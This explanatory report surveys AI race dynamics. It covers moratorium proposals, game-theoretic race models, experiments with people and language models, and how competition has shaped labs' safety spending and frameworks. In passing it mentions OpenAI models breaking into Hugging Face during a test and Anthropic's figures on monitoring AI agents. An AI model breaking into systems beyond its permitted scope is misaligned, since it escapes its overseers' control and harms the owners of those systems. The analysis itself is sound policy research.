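About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence prevented all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, and even counting only people alive today, delaying it by a year would be worthwhile if that reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could accept about 13 years of delay if it removed the risk entirely.

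The result of a moratorium depends mostly on how people use the time. If nobody learned how to control AI during it, just as many people would die, only later. Supporters of a moratorium make the same complaint about pacing. A permanent ban would also give up the benefits. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill partly for this reason, although he thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. Congress could repeal a ban once it was safe to do so, but the condition in the 2025 statement is a better answer because it makes clear from the start what would have to change.

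Raus would rather enforce existing laws against hacking, fraud and theft, and amend them where necessary. That is sensible for ordinary crimes, but it would do little about a disaster that left nobody to sue or caused more damage than any company could pay for. The nonprofits' lawsuit cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

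### Whether one country can stop alone

Raus also argues that China would ignore an American ban, leaving the United States defenceless while companies such as DeepSeek kept improving. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others, but the American ban would not wait for them. Casar acknowledges that people in the technology industry have objected to this.

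If the argument for stopping is right, China would have no more reason than the United States to want superintelligence, because neither country could control it. In at least one formal model of the race, self-interest can favour a moratorium for this reason. But Chinese leaders would have to believe that the danger was real and trust that Americans were not secretly continuing. An agreement that neither country could verify might produce the same fear of a sudden disadvantage that makes racing dangerous.

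The argument therefore supports an international ban much better than a national one. If the least cautious developer determines the outcome, stopping the more cautious ones cannot prevent a disaster, though it might delay one by leaving Chinese developers with fewer new models to copy. Krueger specified an international moratorium, and Marcus objects to the bill because its ban is both unilateral and permanent.

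Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, called in September for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping. Later that month he praised Sanders and Casar but declined to endorse their ban, saying "a more measured approach" was necessary. In November his organisation nevertheless joined the lawsuit, which would freeze five American companies and no Chinese ones.

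## What models and simulated races say about competition and precaution

People who want to slow or stop the race usually assume that competition makes developers less careful. Because nobody can rerun the past few years with fewer companies, researchers have studied this with mathematical models of the race, and some have had people play simplified versions of it. A model can show that certain incentives lead to a certain result, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic faces those incentives. Much of the difference between the models' results comes from their assumptions about how the race ends and how bad it is to lose.

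### Two teams and one prize

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

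A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e stands for enmity, where 0 means a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader picks a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − D. By going just below, the second team would win and expect a payoff of almost s − D. If it let the leader win instead, it would expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if:

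s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it picks s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own.

With a capability gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If the enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader takes full precautions and there is no risk.

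The second team never builds anything in these examples, but its willingness to cut corners causes the danger. When the enmity is 0.5, the second team keeps its safety level at 0.2. If the leader raised its own level above 0.4, the second team would win, and the risk of disaster would rise from 60 to 80 percent. This is a formal version of the belief that a careful company cannot risk slowing down, which Jacob Coxon said was common among Anthropic's staff.

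The model's algebra is correct, but nobody can place a real company on its scales. It measures capability and safety in the same units, and every precaution slows a team down, though some real precautions also improve the product. Real companies disagree enormously about how likely a disaster is, whereas the teams in the model know the exact odds.

The result also depends heavily on there being a single prize. In an ordinary business with several suppliers, e would be low and teams would have little reason to cut corners, but the model cannot be used to determine how high e really is. The model ends when the first team finishes, so it leaves out any harm the losers might do later.

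### More rivals and more information

Teams in a real race may not know how large the gap is. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also gave each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and worked out the average risk under three assumptions about what the teams know. Since a team can gain at most 1 point by abandoning all precautions, a higher μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these results for a few examples:

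| Teams | μ | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams.

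More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing can improve its chances only slightly by cutting safety a little, and doing so makes a disaster more likely in all the cases where it would have won anyway. But if it can see a rival just behind it, a small cut could decide the race. Teams that discover a large gap can relax, but when capabilities are random, small gaps are more common than large ones. The last row of the table shows that learning about rivals can still be safer than a team knowing only about itself.

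Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, traced part of this result to the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, a higher score only makes winning more likely:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, but 99 percent when m is 50. They found that a race is safer when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is very decisive. When a small lead adds little to the chance of winning, two close rivals have less to gain from cutting corners.

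The commercial race has not been very decisive so far, because the lead keeps moving between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That would count against secrecy as a safety measure. But if recursive self-improvement made a small lead permanent, the older result might apply again.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness contribute to the risk, and found that the more it did so, the more dangerous the race became. This assumption is more realistic because a developer can cause harm without winning the race, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

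### When ruin is worse than losing

The Oxford model assumes that a disaster is never worse than the worst kind of defeat, which is an odd assumption when the choice is between coming second and human extinction. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and find that two selfish countries might both choose to pause. They are mostly philosophers, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

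Each country either races, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. Four quantities determine what it does:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leading country is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a safe defeat is as good as a victory, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a disaster would be, compared with a benefit of 1 for winning safely.
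- The uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can outweigh a lead.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one country always builds it, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is.

Take two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with σ at 0.1. If both pause or both race, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 percent. With C at 5, meaning that a disaster would be five times as bad as a safe victory would be good, the formulas give these payoffs for the country making the choice:

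| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| It races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

If a country expects the other to pause, it should pause too, because 0.50 is better than 0.08. If it expects the other to race, it should race, because −0.33 is slightly better than −0.43. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, although both countries would prefer mutual pausing. In this example, racing is in a country's interest only if the other country races, whereas the critics of a moratorium whom Roussel and colleagues are answering say it always is.

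Changing C or the capability gap produces four possible outcomes. The examples in the table all use the same W and σ.

| Outcome | What the countries do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal countries, C below about 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Equal countries, C between about 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal countries, C above about 8.9 |
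| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | A gap of 0.2, C between about 1.4 and 3.6 |

If C could not be more than 0, as in the Oxford model, equal countries would always race in this model. Pausing becomes possible once ruin can be much worse than defeat, and if ruin is worse still, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Subversion happens because the leader would probably win anyway and has little reason to take risks, while the weaker country can raise its chance of winning from 12 percent if both pause to 38 percent by racing.

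A larger role for luck and a smaller prize both help by lowering the two thresholds for equal countries. Doubling σ to 0.2 takes them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Keeping σ at 0.1 but reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 takes them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

These thresholds should not be taken literally, because they all depend on the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of experts. In the model, pausing also removes every danger and still leaves one country with superintelligence, so it resembles a slow and perfectly careful project more than the permanent ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed.

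The value of C that matters is the one governments believe in. Roussel and colleagues argue that this value is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national safety institutes. This is good evidence that experts and the public are worried, but weaker evidence about the leaders who would have to agree to a pause. Trump has called the idea of a robot takeover a hoax, which suggests his C is low.

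Roussel and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their analysis: each country chooses only once, and the race stops with the first superintelligence. A defeated country might carry on and build its own, and two independent 15 percent risks would combine to about 28 percent. That would make a race more dangerous, but also make a unilateral pause less useful.

### A race without a finish line

Companies earn money from AI continuously and can change their speed of development at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two such firms, with no finish line or final prize. A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress shrinks them at a smaller rate, β. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, between those limits. There is no danger while the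 best model stays within what existing safety knowledge can make safe. Beyond that point, both firms face a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

In the simplest version, this chance is a fixed rate, λ. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is lower than this, racing pays better, so they race. If one firm keeps racing whatever happens, the other can reduce the danger by slowing down only while it is ahead, because the danger depends on the more advanced model. That leader gives up more than it would if both firms slowed down. It loses (1 − g)α of its own growth, because its rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down. So firms can get stuck in a race until λ rises above (1 − g)α.

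With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a λ of 0.3, the firms race. At 0.7, they might race or keep pace with safety, and both would earn more by keeping pace. At 1.2, a permanent race is no longer stable, because a firm with a lead would gain by keeping pace with safety for a while, even if its rival raced throughout. Fear of disaster can therefore restrain selfish firms without government help, but only if the danger is great enough and the firms know it.

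In the middle range, each firm can deter the other from speeding up by threatening to race forever if it does. The threat works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay before a firm learns of its rival's internal progress. With g at 0.5, a firm that secretly raced for six months would gain a lead equal to three months of work at top speed before anyone could respond. A longer delay makes secret racing more tempting. Above the upper threshold, though, the firms can pace themselves no matter how long the delay is.

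They conclude that embedded evaluators could make pacing easier by revealing unreleased models sooner. In the Oxford model, information about rivals is dangerous because teams choose only once and can use what they learn only to cut corners. Firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to punish cheating. The leading developers seem closer to this second case, since they watch each other's releases and respond within months.

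Pacing can still fail when safety is too far behind. A leading firm would lose profits and remain in danger for so long while safety caught up that it would rather keep racing. This result is awkward for anyone who thinks alignment is already badly behind. But the firms in the model care only about profits, and executives who also care about the people a disaster would kill should be easier to restrain.

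Faster safety research helps in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms pace themselves in response to a much smaller danger. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two countries that choose when to use a risky technology, and finds that making the riskiest technologies safer can encourage countries to use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries use a cautious design with a 2 percent risk of disaster because a more powerful design has a 30 percent risk. If researchers reduce the powerful design's risk to 10 percent, the countries may switch to it, raising the risk they face from 2 to 10 percent.

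Both results can be true. Safety research is more likely to backfire when it makes a dangerous option just safe enough to try. Stafford and colleagues also find that a country slightly behind a bitter rival is more willing to gamble than one that is far behind or has caught up. Helping it catch up could then reduce the danger. That can't happen under the Oxford formula, where a smaller gap always makes the leader less careful.

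Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given, and so does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two countries racing to AGI. Neither model can therefore be used to test Amodei's claim that a careful company in the lead improves safety research for everyone.

### How much the prize contributes

A company might race because it wants the prize, or because other people will suffer most of the harm if something goes wrong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these reasons. In its model, three companies decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period between the first AI that can automate programming for AI research and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger grows with capability and the speed of progress, but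 falls as safety knowledge builds up.

In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a single rule binding them all and chosen for the best joint result, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap between these two risks if done first, but less if done second. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the risk under racing is 25 percent instead of 75.

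Gan makes clear that these figures are illustrations. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing into research, calculates how little of this other motives can explain, and attributes the rest to the contest. This approach partly guarantees that the contest will look important. It fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months, because then no level of competition would make companies put half their computing into research.

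The common rule is also far stricter than it sounds. Halving research extends the period only from 18 to 22 months, because the companies' computing power doubles every six months. According to Gan's formula, extending it to 69 months would require limiting capability research to less than 0.1 percent of computing power. That limit is closer to the moratorium David Krueger wants than to Amodei's pacing.

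Gan's other results are easier to apply because they depend less on the exact numbers. One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing for safety would reduce the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the companies would still be racing. Gan likewise expects the White House accord to do little to slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast companies can move.

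Companies would slow down to the common pace on their own if they all published their discoveries immediately. No company could get ahead, and each one's research would speed up its rivals' models as well as its own. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would help foreign rivals and anyone else who wanted to misuse the results. Still, the effect of immediate publication is a reason to doubt that open research must make a race worse.

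Gan's race has a definite end, after which the danger disappears because a controllable superhuman AI can help align its successors. If such a system stayed dangerous, reaching it later with more safety knowledge would be even more valuable.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly conclude in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, which could be rational for each firm if a rival would build it anyway. Mergers might therefore reduce the risk, but they would also give a few companies the control that worries critics of Amodei's plan.

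### People and language models as players

None of these models shows that people under pressure behave as the equations predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 people recruited online. They competed in pairs, each playing a company and repeatedly choosing between Safe development, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the players did not know when it would finish. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and the two shared the prize if they were level.

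Playing Unsafe increased a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out all their points if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, and a player reached it only by choosing Unsafe every time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that those who disliked risk would play more safely in general. The results supported neither prediction.

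The design of the game may explain the first failure. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would expect about 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, even in the most dangerous version, and would expect about 99 points. In the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this was an extremely decisive race. It is good evidence that people will take risks when a half-step lead wins everything, but weak evidence about a market where a short lead wins much less.

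When Fernández Domingos and Han explored the data afterwards, they found other patterns, most clearly that people copied their rivals. If a player had been level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that one careless company can make others careless, though the analysis cannot prove cause and effect.

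The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made players significantly less likely to choose Unsafe in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply to players who had just chosen Safe and whose rival had too. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite. The experiment does not establish that falling behind makes people reckless, though it may well do so.

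A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The game left out the central feature of the formal models, a disaster that harms everyone, so its results apply more to a company risking its own product than to one risking the world.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and one small Gemini model 83 percent. People averaged 56 percent. They also used a much wider variety of strategies, whereas 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three similar, mostly safe patterns.

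The simulated races do not establish that Claude is more cautious than Gemini, because the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked understanding in detail for only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. Larger models may do much better.

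Small changes in wording also affected the models' choices. Telling Qwen a different story about the same game changed its choices when the letter P stood for Safe, but not when Q did. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was in the lead, but 63 percent when the instructions described its company's executive as very willing to take risks.

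## How competition has affected safety spending and commitments

If the models are right, a developer with close rivals should spend less on precautions than it would without them. The best test would compare each company's safety budget over several years with the size of its lead, but developers publish too little for outsiders to do this. The available evidence is a few spending figures, changes to companies' published rules, grades from outside experts, and testimony from people who have resigned.

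### What counts as safety work

Two developers could do the same work and report very different safety budgets, because each has to decide what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm, but also easier to sell. A tool for explaining a model's strange answers might reveal a hidden goal or an ordinary bug.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that could support a limit on capability research and that companies could not escape by relabelling their work. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but the limit would then restrict safety research too. They therefore exempt some narrow safety and product work, though they would rather count too much as capability research than too little. They also ignore activities that need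 little computing power. This exclusion makes sense for limiting the pace of capability research, but a measure of safety spending that used it would miss much of the budget, since people do a lot of safety research by reading and thinking.

Computing power is still one of the more useful things to measure. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers it one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify and tracks it to see where developers are concentrating their efforts.

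### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic published figures of this kind on September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei called for pacing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports the main results:

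| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of AI research computing spent on safety, in a sample week in July | About 6% |
| The same share for research carried out by AI | About 12% |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", in August | 26% |
| Agents working at once on the main internal platform, in August | About 30,000 |
| Agents' decisions that the monitoring system blocked, in August | About 1 in 47,000 |

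The estimate that 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing went to safety is low, because the company counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. The figure covers only research, so it presumably excludes the safety filters that run while customers use Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. But a headcount would also be misleading, because automatic systems do most of the monitoring and pass only about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

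Journalists disagreed about what the same figures covered. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of computing went to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work.

One week's figures cannot show whether competition has reduced safety's share, because there is no earlier figure to compare them with. But Anthropic wrote that it would expect its measurements to shift if developers coordinated on pacing, a mild admission that the race affects how it works. That statement applies to all three sets of measurements, not just safety's share.

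OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That would make monitoring about 17 percent of the combined total. This share can't be compared with Anthropic's 6 percent of all research computing, because OpenAI's estimate covers only certain activities, mainly those in which models use tools.

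The best available evidence on xAI concerns its staff. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no sign of a meaningful safety team there. Their comments on Google DeepMind and Meta are mostly about rules and governance, so they don't help much in comparing safety budgets.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". But about six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it received far less, from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the company did not immediately comment. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent,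 according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left by late August.

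One of Fortune's sources said that nobody had told the team whether OpenAI's promise meant 20 percent of its computing power in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Suppose, hypothetically, that this tripled in the following year. Twenty percent of the old amount would then be about 7 percent of the new total, and 5 percent would be about 1.7 percent. OpenAI could have given the team the smaller share and still claimed to be on schedule.

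Few people would have understood the announcement that way, and the team's own members evidently did not. The sources may have been biased, since researchers nearly always want more chips, but several gave the same account. The episode is good evidence that a spending promise means little without a schedule and an agreed way to calculate it, but weaker evidence about the effect of competition. Leike's remark suggests that OpenAI gave priority over the team to products, which it needed to compete for customers, but OpenAI's managers may also have doubted that the research was worth more chips.

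### How the written rules changed

Safety frameworks are easier to follow over time because developers publish each version. In its first framework, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards for the next level of capability were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, was slightly less direct: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

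Some of the early changes that Anthropic (2026) lists in its history of the policy had little obvious connection with rivals. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval led to rushed work. It also downgraded a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without help, because it decided that this ability, at the level first considered, did not require stricter safeguards.

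A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is more suspicious. Its security standard for preventing theft of its models already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic widened that exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders in the same month that it first put the broader set of safeguards into effect. It called the revision minor, and it may have been, but a company that relaxes a standard just as it has to meet it is probably trying to avoid a delay or an expense.

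When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for large-scale disinformation voluntary.

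The conditions would stop OpenAI from starting a race to the bottom, but if a rival released a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could cut its own heavily and still be more protective than the rival. The third condition would also restrain OpenAI less as dangerous models spread, because each new one would add less to the overall risk. OpenAI had promised in its 2018 charter to help a careful rival that got ahead, but it was now preparing for a careless one. That January, DeepSeek had released R1, which was about four months behind the best closed models. The timing is consistent with the idea that closer rivals led OpenAI to add the clause, but cannot prove it.

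### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with a *Responsible Scaling Policy* that separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to taking the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. This is close to the reasoning in the Oxford model, where the leader lowers its own safety to stop a more reckless team from winning.

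The company gave reporters the same reason. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that did not depend on rivals. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. In addition, one company might not be able to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report had found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need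 government help.

These difficulties are real, but competition makes the first one worse. Anthropic complained that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company without rivals could wait for the results before building its next model.

Anthropic gave up a written safety commitment because it expected that keeping it would put the company at too great a disadvantage against competitors. It admitted that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused and reckless ones took over, had "not yet arisen". This is the most direct evidence that competition has weakened such a commitment, since the company named competition as the cause. The explanation may be incomplete, because blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a promise was inconvenient.

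The February policy replaced the old promise with three narrower ones. Anthropic defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
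| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

METR found that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, so the threshold may be near, although METR compared it with 2024 and 2025 rather than 2018–2024. But the first promise applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The second would be hard to trigger if xAI or DeepSeek were close to such a model, since both have failing grades for safety. Anthropic would therefore have no duty to delay under either promise in a close race with at least one careless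 competitor, which is when people worry most about safety.

At the same time, Anthropic committed to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to have outside experts review it in some cases. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are just as risky, it must compare itself with those rivals in the report and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Outsiders may therefore be able to see when competition has affected a decision, unless the company removes the relevant passages.

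In April the developer added a sentence confirming that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. In November it delayed its next training run, though no rule required it to. Weaker promises do not always lead to worse behaviour, but outsiders can no longer rely on the developer to pause.

Google DeepMind has also weakened its commitment to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. But it has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models that only its own staff use. Reviewers could not tell which body inside the company could block a release that executives wanted. Meta, too, has added detail to its framework while retreating from a promise to pause. Because this pattern appears at four competing companies, Anthropic's change was probably not only about its own unusual policy.

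### What the grades measure

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index partly to counteract competition. According to the index's two-page summary, competitive pressure may reward profits over safety, and the institute hopes that comparing companies in public will push them to meet higher standards.

For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents and a survey. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

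eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the index with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. No company scored above a C− in "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of the seven experts, David Krueger, wants an indefinite moratorium. Severe graders would lower every company's marks, but would not necessarily favour Anthropic over Google. Missing responses are a bigger problem. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. All three companies with failing grades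 are among these four, so their scores may partly reflect how little they disclose. Mistral also objected that the method did not suit a company that makes open models.

The grades change little when companies change their commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that the same three companies led the previous edition, in December 2025, with grades of C+ or C. Reviewers then complained that all three had weakened their promises to pause, which one called a "moving goalpost", but the top grades stayed in the same range. Stuart Russell, another of the experts, said that companies were now planning to release models even if they were demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than Anthropic's policy. The company stopped promising to pause but did not announce that it would release unsafe models.

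The gap between grades of 2.66 and 0.47 suggests that competition leaves companies considerable choice, since they are all in the same market. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that outsiders cannot always tell when it had no other option. The three companies with the best grades also have the strongest models, so developers may become less careful when they fall behind. But the leaders are also richer and face more public scrutiny, and either could explain their better grades.

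### The resignations of 2026

Jon Benton and then Jacob Coxon left Anthropic shortly before Amodei's September essay. Coxon warned that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Benton accused them of "underinvesting in safety", Business Standard reported.

Employees can see how managers divide up chips and staff, and what happens when a safety check threatens a deadline. Their testimony is most useful when it is specific, like the accounts people gave Fortune of OpenAI's 20 percent commitment. Benton's accusation about spending is a judgment about how much would be enough, so a company could double its safety budget and still deserve the accusation. Coxon's statement about a race is better evidence of how people inside Anthropic understood their situation.

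People who resign in protest are also a biased sample, because satisfied colleagues have less reason to speak publicly. A company that recruits people who worry about AI will probably have more of these resignations than one that doesn't. So even though both worked for the company with the best safety grade, their resignations don't show that the grade is wrong.

### Other explanations

A company could spend a smaller share of its budget on safety and still do as much safety work or more, if its total spending grew enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI. In a hypothetical case, if a developer's research computing grew fivefold while safety's share fell from 12 to 6 percent, its safety researchers would have two and a half times as much computing as before.

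Whether that would be enough depends on the kind of safety work. Monitoring 30,000 agents takes far more computing than monitoring 3,000, but inventing a better training method doesn't necessarily cost more when there are more agents. By the logic of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger budget would still be inadequate if capability advanced faster than safety knowledge.

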